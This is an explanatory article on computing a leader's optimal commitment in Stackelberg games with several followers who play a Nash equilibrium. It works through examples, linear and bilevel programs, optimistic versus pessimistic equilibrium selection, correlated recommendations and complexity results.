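# Stackelberg games with one leader and several followers who play a Nash equilibrium: how the leader's strategy is computed

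## The problem and the concepts it uses

In a Stackelberg game, one player, the leader, chooses a strategy first, and the other players, the followers, observe that choice before making their own. The game is named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who described such a contest between firms in 1934. With a single follower, the leader only has to foresee how one player will respond. With several followers whose payoffs depend on one another, the leader's choice determines the game they play among themselves. They are usually assumed to play a Nash equilibrium of that game, which is a profile of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. Finding the leader's best strategy therefore means solving an optimisation problem that contains an equilibrium problem. The leader could be an electricity producer that fixes its output before its smaller rivals do, or a security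 agency that has to post its guards while several uncoordinated attackers watch.

### The value of committing

*On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) illustrates the advantage of moving first with a game small enough to solve by inspection. The leader picks a row and the follower picks a column. Each cell lists the leader's payoff first, then the follower's.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
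| **U** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **D** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Suppose first that both players choose at the same time. U gives the leader more than D in either column, so the follower expects U and plays L, and each gets 1. Now let the leader commit to D visibly and irreversibly. The follower's best response is then R, and the leader gets 2. Announcing D without committing to it would achieve nothing, because the leader would still prefer U when the moment came, and the follower knows it.

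The leader can do better still by committing to a mixed strategy, which is a probability distribution over actions, instead of a pure strategy, which is a single action. If she commits to D with probability 0.51 and U with probability 0.49, the follower expects 0.51 from R and 0.49 from L, so he plays R, and her expected payoff is 0.49 · 3 + 0.51 · 2 = 2.49. Her payoff approaches 2.5 as she moves closer to an even split. At an even split the follower is indifferent, so she gets 2.5 if he breaks the tie in her favour by playing R, but 0.5 if he plays L.

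All this depends on the follower knowing the probabilities but not the outcome of the draw. An attacker can similarly learn how often guards staff a checkpoint without knowing whether they will be there tonight. If the leader tossed a coin and then openly committed to the resulting action, the follower would respond to that action, and the leader could never average more than the 2 she gets from D.

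### Strategies, equilibria and two ways of writing payoffs

The leader's strategy is x, where $x_i$ is the probability that she plays action i, and the strategies of the n followers are $y = (y_1, \dots, y_n)$. The leader's expected payoff is u(x, y) and follower f's is $u_f(x, y)$. A best response is a strategy that maximises a player's payoff given the other players' strategies. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's strategy is a best response to the others'. Once the leader has committed to x, the followers play a simultaneous game among themselves, called the followers' game, and its Nash equilibria generally change with x.

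The literature on finite games commonly uses two representations of payoffs. A normal-form game is a table that lists each player's payoff for every combination of actions. In a polymatrix game, each player's payoff is a sum of two-player payoffs, one for each other player. With five players and ten actions each, a player's normal-form table has 100,000 entries, while the polymatrix version needs four tables of 100. Basilico, Coniglio and colleagues point out in *Bilevel programming methods for computing single-leader-multi-follower equilibria* that the expected payoffs also differ algebraically. In normal form, an expected payoff multiplies together the probabilities of all the players, so its degree as a polynomial equals the number of players, whereas in a polymatrix game the degree is always two. The polymatrix form suits games with several uncoordinated attackers who are each interested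 only in damaging the defender.

### One follower: a linear program for each action

Against a single follower an efficient method exists, which Conitzer and Sandholm published in 2006 and von Stengel and Zamir in 2010. It rests on the fact that a lone follower never needs to mix. For a fixed x his expected payoff is linear in his own probabilities, so some single action does at least as well as any mixture. The leader can therefore go through the follower's actions one at a time and ask of each action j*: among all the strategies x to which j* is a best response, which pays me most? Writing u(i, j) and $u_1(i, j)$ for the payoffs when the leader plays i and the follower j, the question becomes a linear program:

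$$\max_x \; \sum_i u(i, j^*)\, x_i$$

$$\text{subject to} \quad \sum_i \big[u_1(i, j^*) - u_1(i, j)\big]\, x_i \ge 0 \ \text{ for every } j, \qquad \sum_i x_i = 1, \quad x_i \ge 0.$$

The first constraint ensures that no alternative action j gives the follower a higher payoff than j*. If an action is never a best response to any leader strategy, its program has no feasible solution. Among the remaining programs, the leader chooses the one with the highest optimal value and commits to the strategy x that solves it.

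The game in the table above gives two programs, one for each of the follower's actions. For R, the leader maximises $3x_U + 2x_D$ subject to $x_D \ge x_U$, and the solution is the even split, worth 2.5. For L, she maximises $x_U$ subject to $x_U \ge x_D$, and the solution is the pure strategy U, worth 1. She therefore commits to the even split, and the follower plays R.

Linear programs can be solved in polynomial time, so the whole problem can be too. Trying out a grid of mixed strategies instead scales badly with the number of actions. If the leader has ten actions and considers only whole-percentage probabilities, there are about 4.3 trillion strategies to try, and the best of them may still not be optimal.

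Committing to a pure strategy can be disastrous for the leader, as announcing Rock in Rock-Paper-Scissors would be, but with a mixed strategy she can always do at least as well as in simultaneous play if the follower breaks ties in her favour. Conitzer's intuition is that if the leader commits to her part of any Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game, every action the follower was using remains a best response. The follower then chooses the best response that she prefers, so she gets at least her equilibrium payoff. Without the assumption about ties, each game may give the leader a range of payoffs. In *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, von Stengel and Zamir (2010) prove that her range under commitment is still at least as favourable as her range in simultaneous play. They add that most of their conclusions no longer hold with three or more players.

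### What changes with several followers

With two followers, a leader who commits first can be guaranteed less than she would get in any equilibrium of the simultaneous game. Suppose each follower wants only to choose the same side as the other, left or right, and the leader also picks a side. She gets 1 if the followers choose different sides or both choose hers, and 0 if they both choose the other side. The followers' game has three equilibria: both choose left, both choose right, or both toss a fair coin. In simultaneous play the leader's strategy is a best response to whichever of these occurs, so she gets 1, 1 or 3/4. If she commits first, the followers may both choose the side she made less likely, so the most she can guarantee herself is 1/2, by choosing each side with equal probability. Against a single follower she could often remove a bad response by shifting her probabilities slightly.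 That doesn't work here, because each follower strictly prefers to match the other whatever the leader does.

The algorithm also does not always work with several followers. The natural extension is to write one linear program for each combination of follower actions, with constraints that make each follower's action a best response to the leader's mixture and to the other followers' actions. If followers can play only pure strategies, this finds the leader's best commitment, provided that they settle on the equilibrium she prefers, although the number of programs multiplies with each added follower. But a followers' game may have no equilibrium in pure strategies, and then all of these programs are infeasible.

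A small example shows what takes their place. Two followers each choose heads or tails. Follower 1 wants to match and follower 2 wants to mismatch, and each normally gets 1 for succeeding. The leader has two actions, A and B. If she plays A, a match on heads is worth 2 to follower 1 instead of 1. Let x be the probability of A, and let $y_1$ and $y_2$ be the probabilities with which the followers play heads. No pair of pure strategies is stable, since one follower always wants to switch. In equilibrium each must therefore be indifferent between heads and tails. For follower 2 this requires $y_1 = 1/2$. For follower 1 it requires

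$$(1 + x)\, y_2 = 1 - y_2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad y_2 = \frac{1}{2 + x}.$$

When the leader raises the stakes for follower 1, only follower 2 changes behaviour and plays heads less often, even though the leader's action does not enter follower 2's payoff. The followers' responses depend on one another, so computing either one from x requires solving for both.

The equilibrium condition is not linear because it contains the product of two unknowns, x and $y_2$. Suppose that the leader gets 1 whenever follower 2 plays tails and loses 0.16 whenever she herself plays A. Her payoff is then $1 - 1/(2+x) - 0.16x$, which peaks at 0.52 when x = 1/2. Always playing B would give her 0.50, and always playing A about 0.507. Without commitment, playing A would only lower her payoff, so she would play B and get 0.50.

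### The problem in two levels

In general form, the leader solves

$$\max_{x,\,y} \; u(x, y) \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad y_f \in \arg\max_{z_f} \; u_f(x, z_f, y_{-f}) \ \text{ for every follower } f,$$

where $y_{-f}$ stands for the strategies of all followers other than f, and each player's strategy ranges over his or her own feasible set. The constraints together require y to be a Nash equilibrium of the followers' game at x. An optimal x, together with the equilibrium that the followers play in response, is a Stackelberg-Nash equilibrium. For one leader and two followers in normal form, the leader's payoff written out is $\sum_{i,j,k} U^{ijk} x_i\, y_{1j}\, y_{2k}$, where $U^{ijk}$ is the table entry for the three actions i, j and k.

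In the standard terms, used in *Multi-Leader-Follower Games* (Hu and Fukushima, 2015), the leader optimises the upper-level problem and the followers jointly solve the lower-level problem, in which the leader's decision is a parameter. Optimisation researchers call the whole a bilevel program. Each follower maximises his own payoff, and in general the followers do not maximise a common objective, so the constraint is an equilibrium condition rather than a single optimisation problem.

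The strategies in this statement can be probabilities or continuous decisions such as quantities or prices. Many papers have the players minimise costs, which only reverses the signs. The existence of a lower-level equilibrium is rarely a problem. A well-known result, restated by Hu and Fukushima, guarantees at least one Nash equilibrium when every player's strategy set is nonempty, convex and compact (closed and bounded, in finite dimensions) and every player's cost is continuous, and convex in that player's own decision. Mixed strategies in a finite game meet these conditions for every x.

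When the followers' game has several equilibria, maximising over both x and y lets the leader pick the one she likes best, which is the optimistic case. In the pessimistic case, the followers play the equilibrium that is worst for her, so she chooses x to maximise the minimum over y. *Coordinating Followers to Reach Better Equilibria* (2021) begins by assuming that there is a single equilibrium for each leader strategy. It also states an assumption that most of this literature shares, that the followers know one another's payoffs and possible strategies. The leader needs the same knowledge to predict what they will do.

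### Origins

In Stackelberg's own setting, the follower observed the leader's actual choice. In the textbook case, two firms choose how much to produce, and the firm that commits first can earn considerably more than it would under Cournot competition, in which both choose at once. *Stackelberg-Nash-Cournot Equilibria* (Sherali, Soyster and Murphy, 1983) ext
ends this to one leading firm and N followers. Each follower takes its rivals' output as given, while the leader accounts for the followers' combined reaction. The paper examines when an equilibrium exists and is unique, and gives an algorithm for computing equilibria.

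Computer scientists took up commitment in finite games much later, beginning with Conitzer and Sandholm's 2006 paper. Much of the interest since then has come from security, with applications at Los Angeles airport and in the United States Coast Guard. Most of this work concerned games with one follower. In *Methods for finding leader–follower equilibria with multiple followers* (2017), Basilico, Coniglio and Gatti presented, to their knowledge, the first exact and approximate methods for general finite games in which the followers play a Nash equilibrium.

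### Followers who do not play Nash

Instead of playing a Nash equilibrium, the followers may move one after another, each observing the earlier choices. Every follower except the last then acts as a leader to those who move later. Finding the first player's best commitment in this case is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists for it unless P = NP.

The followers may instead coordinate. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a combination of actions from a publicly known distribution and privately tells each player which action to take. The distribution is chosen so that no player gains by disobeying. In 2011, Conitzer and Korzhyk gave the mediator's role to the leader, who commits to a distribution over everyone's actions, plays her own drawn action and sends each follower a recommendation. The best such commitment can be computed in polynomial time in a normal-form game.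 It gives the leader the same payoff as the best ordinary mixed commitment when there is only one follower. Castiglioni, Marchesi and Gatti note in *Be a Leader or Become a Follower* (2019) that it can give her a higher payoff when there are two or more.

The Nash case is harder because the players must randomise independently. The conditions for obeying a recommendation are linear in the probabilities of the *combinations* of actions, so a single linear program can handle them. Nash play also requires the probability of each combination to be a product of individual probabilities. This requirement is not linear, and it produces the product of x and $y_2$ in the heads-or-tails example. A modeller can drop it only where the followers have some means of coordinating, as when a road authority sends drivers recommendations and can expect them to listen. Rival firms, or attackers with no contact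 with each other, choose simultaneously and independently, so Nash equilibrium is the more natural assumption for them, even though it is harder to compute.

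## Choosing which equilibrium the followers are assumed to play

For a commitment x, let E(x) be the set of Nash equilibria of the followers' game. If E(x) contains a single profile y, the leader's payoff from committing to x is u(x, y). If it contains several, x alone does not determine her payoff, so the best x is undefined until she assumes which equilibrium the followers will play.

When there are several followers, the assumption about which equilibrium they play can change both the value of the game and the strategy the leader should choose. With one follower, the assumption often only determines how ties are broken, and the leader can often avoid a tie by shifting her probabilities slightly, which barely reduces her expected payoff, as in Conitzer's two-by-two game.

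### A game with two equilibria

*Computing a Pessimistic Leader-Follower Equilibrium with Multiple Followers* (Coniglio, Gatti and Marchesi, 2018) shows this in a game with two actions per player. The leader chooses table I or II, follower 1 chooses the row (T or B), and follower 2 chooses the column (L or R). Each cell lists the payoffs of the leader, follower 1 and follower 2, in that order.

| | I, L | I, R | II, L | II, R |
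|---|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | 0, 1, 1 | 5, 2, 2 | 0, 0, 0 | 10, 2, 2 |
| **B** | 1, ½, ½ | 0, 1, 1 | 1, ½, ½ | 0, 0, 0 |

Suppose that the leader plays II with probability r, so that x = (1 − r, r). The followers then face the weighted average of the two tables:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 0, 1 − r, 1 − r | 5 + 5r, 2, 2 |
| **B** | 1, ½, ½ | 0, 1 − r, 1 − r |

At (T, R) each follower gets 2 and would get only 1 − r by switching alone, so this is an equilibrium for every r. The leader gets 5 + 5r there. At (B, L) each follower gets ½ and would get 1 − r by switching alone, so this is an equilibrium only if r ≥ ½. The leader gets 1 there. The other two cells are never equilibria, because at (T, L) follower 2 would move to R and at (B, R) follower 1 would move to T.

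Raising r increases the leader's payoff at (T, R), but from r = ½ onwards it also makes (B, L) stable:

| r | Payoff at (T, R) | Payoff at (B, L) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | not an equilibrium |
| 0.25 | 6.25 | not an equilibrium |
| 0.49 | 7.45 | not an equilibrium |
| 0.5 | 7.5 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 8.75 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 1 |

Coniglio and his co-authors let the followers play only pure strategies. If the followers may also mix, a third equilibrium appears for r > ½, in which follower 1 plays B and follower 2 plays L, each with probability 2(1 + r)/(1 + 4r). The leader's payoff in this equilibrium is between about 0.89 and 1.04, depending on r. For r < ½, mixing adds no equilibrium, because follower 1 gets more from T than from B in either column, and follower 2's best response to T is R.

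### The optimistic and pessimistic cases

An optimistic leader assumes the equilibrium that is best for her:

$$\max_x \; \max_{y \in E(x)} u(x, y).$$

In the example she looks only at the payoff 5 + 5r, so she chooses r = 1 and expects 10. A pessimistic leader assumes the worst equilibrium:

$$\sup_x \; \min_{y \in E(x)} u(x, y).$$

The leader's payoff is 5 + 5r when r is below ½, but it falls to 1 at r = ½. With mixing, it falls slightly further just above ½. She therefore wants r as close to ½ as possible without reaching it. Choosing r = ½ − δ gives her 7.5 − 5δ, so the supremum is 7.5, but no strategy attains it. In practice she chooses a small δ. For example, r = 0.49 gives her 0.05 less than the supremum. Castiglioni and colleagues note that the corresponding terms for games with a single follower are strong and weak Stackelberg equilibrium.

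The way equilibria behave in the limit explains why the optimistic problem has a maximum and the pessimistic one may not. If a sequence of commitments approaches x and we choose an equilibrium for each, any limit of these equilibria is an equilibrium at x, since payoffs are continuous and a Nash equilibrium requires only that no deviation be strictly better. But x may also have equilibria that the commitments in the sequence lack. For example, (B, L) is an equilibrium at r = ½ but not when r is just below ½. Additional equilibria can only raise the leader's best payoff and lower the worst one. The optimistic payoff can therefore jump up at a limit but not down, which guarantees a maximum, while the pessimistic payoff can drop at the very commitment the leader would otherwise choose. The property that limits of equilibria are equilibria is a form of upper semicontinuity. *Stability of ideal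 Nash equilibrium points in generalized multi-criteria games* (2026) applies it to problems in which each follower has several objectives.

The optimistic case is also more convenient, because it has no minimisation nested inside the maximisation. *Games in Product Form for Demand Response Modelling* (2025) describes it as the most common approach in bilevel optimisation. Convenience doesn't show that the followers will play the equilibrium the leader prefers, but there is a better argument for assuming so when she can speak to them before they act. If she publicly proposes an equilibrium and each follower expects the others to go along, none of them gains by deviating alone.

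The pessimistic case requires no such expectation. Basilico and colleagues associate it with a risk-averse leader and the optimistic case with a risk-taking one. The leader is guaranteed at least the pessimistic payoff whichever equilibrium the followers play, provided they play one.

The pessimistic leader's guarantee can be far below the payoff the optimistic leader expects. In a second game by Coniglio and colleagues, with a parameter μ > 1, one equilibrium exists for every r and gives the leader 1 + r(μ − 1). Another gives 2μ but exists only at r = ½. The optimistic leader plays r = ½ and expects 2μ, while the pessimistic leader plays r = 1 and gets μ. The difference is μ, which can be arbitrarily large. However, the optimistic leader must play r = ½ exactly to have any chance of getting 2μ.

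### Drawing the equilibrium at random

The followers may reach different equilibria on different occasions without favouring or opposing the leader. *Coordinating Followers to Reach Better Equilibria* gives drivers choosing routes and security games with several defenders as examples. If D(x) is the probability distribution over the equilibria in E(x), the leader should maximise her expected payoff:

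$$\sup_x \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim D(x)}\big[u(x, y)\big].$$

The paper proves that when this is the right description, a leader who plans for either extreme can do arbitrarily worse than she could have. In the proof, she chooses among three strategies, each of which gives two followers a three-by-three game with three pure equilibria. Both followers get 1 at an equilibrium and 0 in every other cell, and they reach each equilibrium with probability 1/3. The equilibrium cells, and the leader's payoffs in them, differ from one strategy to another. Let C be a large number and ε a small positive one.

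| Strategy | Leader's payoffs at the three equilibria | Best | Worst | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C, 0, −C | C | −C | 0 |
| 2 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | C − ε, C − ε, −ε | C − ε | −ε | 2C/3 − ε |

The optimistic leader picks strategy 1 and the pessimistic leader picks strategy 2. Both strategies earn 0 on average, while strategy 3 earns about 2C/3. Neither leader considers how likely the outcomes are. The optimistic leader rejects strategy 3 because its best outcome is worse than strategy 1's by ε, and the pessimistic leader rejects it because its worst outcome is worse than strategy 2's by ε.

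A simple compromise avoids the mistake in this game. *Games in Product Form for Demand Response Modelling*, which considers one leader and one follower, suggests weighting the two extremes by a probability of cooperation θ. With several followers the rule becomes

$$\sup_x \; \Big[\theta \max_{y \in E(x)} u(x, y) + (1 - \theta) \min_{y \in E(x)} u(x, y)\Big].$$

The compromise gives strategy 1 a score of (2θ − 1)C, strategy 2 a score of 0, and strategy 3 a score of θC − ε. Strategy 3 scores highest when θ is between ε/C and 1 − ε/C. With C = 100 and ε = 1, that range is between 1% and 99%. The compromise leaves out every equilibrium between the best and the worst, so it cannot replace the full expectation when the leader knows D(x).

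The leader often won't know how likely the followers are to play each equilibrium. She needs these probabilities for every commitment x she is considering, including ones she has never tried, and they may change with x. Where no formula for the distribution is available, *Coordinating Followers to Reach Better Equilibria* proposes estimating it from equilibria sampled in the past.

Sometimes the leader needs only a rough estimate of how likely the followers are to play each equilibrium. In the game with tables I and II, suppose that the followers play pure strategies and settle on (T, R) with probability θ whenever (B, L) is also an equilibrium. At r = 1 the leader then expects 10θ + (1 − θ) = 1 + 9θ. This exceeds the 7.5 that she can almost secure by keeping r below ½ only if θ is greater than 13/18, or about 72%, so she only has to judge whether θ is above that threshold.

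### Sending the followers recommendations

If the leader can send private recommendations, she can influence the followers' choice instead of guessing it. Conitzer and Korzhyk (2011), in *Commitment to Correlated Strategies*, give the linear program for her best commitment of this kind. For two followers, let $p_{ijk}$ be the probability that the leader plays i and recommends j to follower 1 and k to follower 2. With $U^{ijk}$, $U_1^{ijk}$ and $U_2^{ijk}$ for the payoffs of the leader and the two followers, she solves

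$$\max_p \; \sum_{i,j,k} U^{ijk}\, p_{ijk}$$

$$\text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i,k} \big(U_1^{ijk} - U_1^{ij'k}\big)\, p_{ijk} \ge 0 \ \text{ for all } j, j',$$

$$\sum_{i,j} \big(U_2^{ijk} - U_2^{ijk'}\big)\, p_{ijk} \ge 0 \ \text{ for all } k, k', \qquad \sum_{i,j,k} p_{ijk} = 1, \quad p_{ijk} \ge 0.$$

The first constraint applies to follower 1 after he receives recommendation j. Dividing the constraint by the probability of that recommendation gives his expected gain from obeying instead of playing j', which must not be negative. The second constraint does the same for follower 2. The leader has no such constraint because she has committed to playing her part. With ten actions per player, the program has 1,000 variables and 180 obedience constraints, which is small for a modern solver.

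Conitzer and Korzhyk illustrate the gain with a game set in a wildlife refuge. The manager goes to one of two open places, A or B. A lion chooses A, B or a hiding place, and a photographer chooses A, B or her home. The manager gets 2 if she is in the same place as the lion, 1 if the lion is at the other open place, and 0 if the lion hides. The lion gets 0 if the manager or the photographer is in the same place, and 1 otherwise. The photographer gets 2 for finding the lion, 1 for staying at home, and 0 for going out and not finding the lion.

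The manager's best correlated commitment is to toss a coin between A and B, send the lion to the other place, and tell the photographer to stay at home. This always gives the manager 1. The photographer doesn't know which way the coin fell, so she would get 1 on average by going out, no more than by staying at home.

Without recommendations, the manager can get at most ½. If she might be at either open place, the lion hides, because only hiding guarantees him a payoff of 1. If she commits to A, the lion may go to B, but he can't do so more than half the time in equilibrium, because the photographer would then go to B and the lion would rather hide. So the optimistic value is ½. The pessimistic value is 0, because there is always an equilibrium in which the lion hides.

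Even with recommendations, the manager depends on goodwill. The lion gets 1 whether he obeys or hides, so he may hide. The linear program finds the leader's best distribution among all those that the followers have no reason to disobey, so it is optimistic too. Still, a follower who has received a recommendation has more reason to expect the others to play their parts than one who has received none.

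The linear program also gives an upper bound on the optimistic value when the followers cannot receive recommendations. This is because any commitment x, combined with a Nash equilibrium y in E(x), satisfies all the program's constraints. If the program's solution is a product of independent probabilities for the individual players, the followers' parts form a Nash equilibrium, so the bound is exact and the solution is also optimal for the optimistic problem.

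How often this happens depends on the game. Conitzer and Korzhyk solved 50 games of each of several types, with ten actions per player. The solution was a product distribution in 16% of three-player games with random payoffs, 2% of four-player games with random payoffs, and all of the majority-voting games. A solver may return a correlated solution even when an equally good independent one exists, so the bound may be exact more often than these figures show.

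### Restricting the followers to pure strategies

Pure equilibria are far easier to handle than mixed ones. Given x, one can list the followers' combinations of actions and check each for profitable deviations, whereas computing even one mixed equilibrium is hard with only two followers. Restricting the followers to pure equilibria is reasonable when the structure of their game ensures that one exists. Coniglio and colleagues name toll-setting problems, potential games, and the narrower class of congestion games, in which a player's payoff from using a resource such as a road depends on how many players use it.

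They also show that in games without special structure, at least one of the leader's pure actions usually leaves the followers with a game that has a pure equilibrium. If payoffs are independent and uniformly random, the chance that a followers' game has at least one pure equilibrium approaches 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, as the number of followers' actions grows. Each pure action of the leader produces a separate followers' game, so if she has ten actions and the chance is 63% for each, all ten games would lack a pure equilibrium only about once in 22,000 cases.

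This result guarantees only that some commitment leads to a pure equilibrium, and that commitment may be a poor one for the leader. It also assumes independent payoffs, which are rare in real games. In games like the earlier heads-or-tails example, no commitment produces a pure equilibrium, however many actions the leader has.

Whether it makes sense for followers to mix also depends on how often they act. Basilico and colleagues suggest that it does in a repeated setting, where the leader commits once and the followers draw new actions in every round. Mixing seems less plausible for a one-off decision, such as where a firm builds a factory.

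A pessimistic leader needs to be especially careful about considering only pure equilibria, because leaving out mixed equilibria can make a commitment look safer than it is. With tables I and II, the leader's payoff at r = 0.7 is 1 in the worst pure equilibrium but about 0.89 in the mixed equilibrium. The loss is small here and does not affect the supremum of 7.5, but in other games it could be larger or change the supremum. A guarantee computed over pure equilibria therefore holds only if the followers play pure strategies.

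### Whether the followers would take sides

One objection to both the optimistic and pessimistic assumptions is that the followers pursue their own payoffs and have no reason to help or harm the leader. Li, Zhang and Zhu (2026) raise it against the optimistic assumption in *Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader*. A single follower with several best responses is indifferent between them, so he loses nothing by choosing the one the leader prefers, but several followers are not generally indifferent between their equilibria and may all prefer one that hurts her.

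In their example, the leader's payoff is minus the sum of the two followers' payoffs. Each follower chooses 0 or 1, and both get 0 if they choose differently. If the leader plays 0, the followers get 2 each by both choosing 0, or 3 each by both choosing 1. If she plays 1, they get 1 each by both choosing 0, or 100 each by both choosing 1. An optimistic leader plays 1 because she assumes the followers will both choose 0, which would give her −2. But the followers do better by both choosing 1, which gives her −200. Playing 0 would have guaranteed her at least −6.

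Coniglio and his co-authors reply that the two cases give the tightest possible range for the leader's payoff without an assumption about which equilibrium the followers will play. They say this doesn't assume that the followers could agree on either equilibrium. The claim about the range is right for a fixed x, where her payoff must lie between the minimum and the maximum over E(x). It is also right for the value of the whole problem. Any rule by which the followers select an equilibrium gives her a payoff between these extremes at each x, so the most she could achieve if she knew the rule lies between the pessimistic and optimistic values.

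But the leader's payoff from a particular plan can fall outside this range when her assumption is wrong. In the example by Li and colleagues, the two values are −6 and −2, but the optimistic plan earned −200. With tables I and II, the values are 7.5 and 10, but no commitment guarantees the leader a payoff between them. At r = 1 she may get anything from 1 to 10, and at r = 0.49 she gets exactly 7.45. To judge a plan, she has to compute the lowest and highest payoffs she could get at the same x.

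The followers' payoffs can then help the leader choose. Li and colleagues suggest replacing the worst case with a prediction if the leader has information about which equilibrium the followers will select. In their game, the followers' payoffs favor the equilibrium that is worse for her. In the game of tables I and II, they favor the one that is better for her, (T, R), where each follower gets 2 at r = 1, compared with ½ at (B, L). A follower who thinks the other is equally likely to choose either action also expects more from his action in (T, R), which gives him 1 on average, than from his action in (B, L), which gives him ¼. If this convinces the leader that the chance of (T, R) is above 72%, she should play r = 1, but if she needs a guarantee, she should keep r just below ½.

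## Judging how hard an instance is

How hard it is to compute the leader's best commitment depends on which equilibrium she assumes the followers will play, whether they may use mixed strategies, how many followers there are, and how their actions affect one another's payoffs. In some games the computation time grows only moderately with the size of the input, while in others every known method can take exponential time.

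### What the hardness terms mean

The size of an instance is the amount of data needed to write it down, which for a finite game is mostly its payoffs. Computer scientists call an algorithm efficient if its running time is at most polynomial in this size, and P is the class of problems that have such an algorithm. The class NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check efficiently. The best-known example is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes a logic formula true. The formula (p or q) and (not p) and (p or not q or not s) is satisfiable because it is true when p is false, q is true and s is false, which takes seconds to check. Adding the clause (p or not q or s) would make it unsatisfiable.

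A problem is NP-hard if an efficient algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. The usual proof is a reduction, which for a leader's problem is an efficient procedure that turns any formula into a game whose solution shows whether the formula is satisfiable. Nobody has proved that P and NP differ, but Conitzer and Sandholm point out in *New Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria* that an efficient algorithm for an NP-hard problem would, at least in theory, break current approaches to cryptography. The hardness results below all assume that P and NP differ.

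If finding the optimum is hard, the leader might accept a fraction of it. Suppose her payoffs are never negative. A problem is in Poly-APX if some efficient algorithm always achieves at least 1/f of the optimum, where f is a polynomial in the size of the instance. This guarantee is weak, since if f is the cube of the size, the algorithm may return only a thousandth of the optimum at size 10 and a millionth at size 100. If a problem is not in Poly-APX, no efficient algorithm can provide even this weak guarantee, whatever the polynomial. A Poly-APX-complete problem has such an algorithm but is as hard to approximate as any problem in the class.

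### Known results for finite games

*Leadership in Singleton Congestion Games* (Castiglioni, Marchesi and colleagues, 2018) collects most of the known results. *Computing the Strategy to Commit to in Polymatrix Games (Extended Version)* (De Nittis, Marchesi and Gatti, 2018) proves those for polymatrix games in which the followers play pure strategies and either the leader is pessimistic or the number of followers is unlimited. The leader may play a mixed strategy in every row of the table, and every problem listed there as outside Poly-APX is also NP-hard.

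| Game | Followers | Their strategies | Optimistic | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal form | 1 | pure or mixed | polynomial | polynomial |
| Normal form | 2 | pure | polynomial | NP-hard |
| Normal form | 3 or more | pure | polynomial | not in Poly-APX |
| Normal form or polymatrix | 2 or more | mixed | not in Poly-APX | not in Poly-APX |
| Polymatrix | fixed number, 3 or more | pure | polynomial | not in Poly-APX |
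| Polymatrix | unlimited | pure | not in Poly-APX | not in Poly-APX |

When n followers with m actions each play pure strategies, an optimistic leader's strategy can be computed by solving one linear program for each combination of the followers' actions, or $m^n$ programs in total. A normal-form table has $m^n$ entries for each of the leader's actions, so the number of programs never exceeds the size of the input. A polymatrix game with 20 followers and ten actions per player needs only 42,000 payoffs, but the followers have $10^{20}$ combinations of actions. This is why the optimistic problem becomes hard when the number of polymatrix followers is unlimited.

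### Why mixed followers make the problem hard

For followers who play mixed strategies, the proof relies on the difficulty of finding a *good* equilibrium. Finding any equilibrium at all is a different problem, which is PPAD-complete even with two players. This is some evidence that it is hard, although researchers understand PPAD less well than NP. The problem is unlikely to be NP-hard, and *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) explains why with a proof by Megiddo and Papadimitriou. Every finite game has an equilibrium, so if a reduction turned formulas into games, any equilibrium of the game for an unsatisfiable formula would be a short, checkable proof that the formula is unsatisfiable. Such proofs would exist for all unsatisfiable formulas only if NP = co-NP, which most researchers doubt.

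Conitzer and Sandholm (2002), in *Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria*, built a two-player game in which a good equilibrium exists only if a given formula is satisfiable. They later changed the payoffs so that the game also rules out approximation. In the later version, for a formula with N variables, both players have the same actions: one for each literal (a variable or its negation), one for each variable, one for each clause, and an extra action f. The table lists a player's payoff for playing the row action against the opponent's column action.

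| | literal | variable or clause | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| **literal** | N − 1, but N − 4 against its own negation | N − 4 | 0 |
| **variable** | N, but 0 against either of its own literals | N − 4 | 0 |
| **clause** | N, but 0 against a literal it contains | N − 4 | 0 |
| **f** | N − 1 | N − 1 | ε |

Suppose an assignment satisfies the formula, and let both players choose each of its N true literals with probability 1/N. Each player then gets N − 1. Switching to a variable earns N against all but one of these literals and 0 against the other, for an average of N − 1. Switching to a clause earns at most N − 1, because every clause contains at least one true literal. Switching to f also earns N − 1. Neither player gains by deviating, so this is an equilibrium.

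If the assignment does not satisfy the formula, some clause contains none of the literals the players are using, and a player who switches to that clause gets N. For example, the formula (p or not q) and (not p or q) is true only when p and q have the same truth value. If the players mix over "p" and "not q", each gets 1. The clause (not p or q) contains neither literal, so a player who switches to it gets 2.

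The remaining payoffs rule out every other equilibrium except one:

- If a player puts less than 1/N in total on the two literals of some variable, the opponent gains by switching to that variable.
- If the players sometimes choose contradictory literals, or ever choose variables or clauses, at least one of them averages less than N − 1 whenever neither plays f, and would do better with f.
- If a player mixes f with literals, the opponent's only best response is f.

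The exception is the equilibrium in which both players always choose f and get ε. It is therefore trivial to find an equilibrium of this game, but hard to determine whether there is a better one.

Basilico and colleagues make these two players the followers and add a leader with a single action. She gets 1 from each follower who plays anything but f and $2^{-m}$ from each who plays f, where m is the number of actions each follower has. Her optimistic value is 2 if the formula is satisfiable and $2 \cdot 2^{-m}$ if it isn't. An algorithm that guaranteed a fraction $1/m^3$ of the optimum would find an equilibrium worth at least $2/m^3$ to her whenever the formula is satisfiable. For m ≥ 10 that is more than $2 \cdot 2^{-m}$, so the algorithm would decide satisfiability. The same argument works for any other polynomial in place of $m^3$ once m is large enough. For the pessimistic case, they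 swap the leader's two payoffs.

Measuring success as a fraction of the optimum has a weakness, because adding a constant to all the leader's payoffs changes the fraction but not the game. The proof doesn't depend on this measure, because the leader's values in the two cases lie at opposite ends of her payoff range. No efficient algorithm can therefore be guaranteed to compute her value to within, say, 40% of that range.

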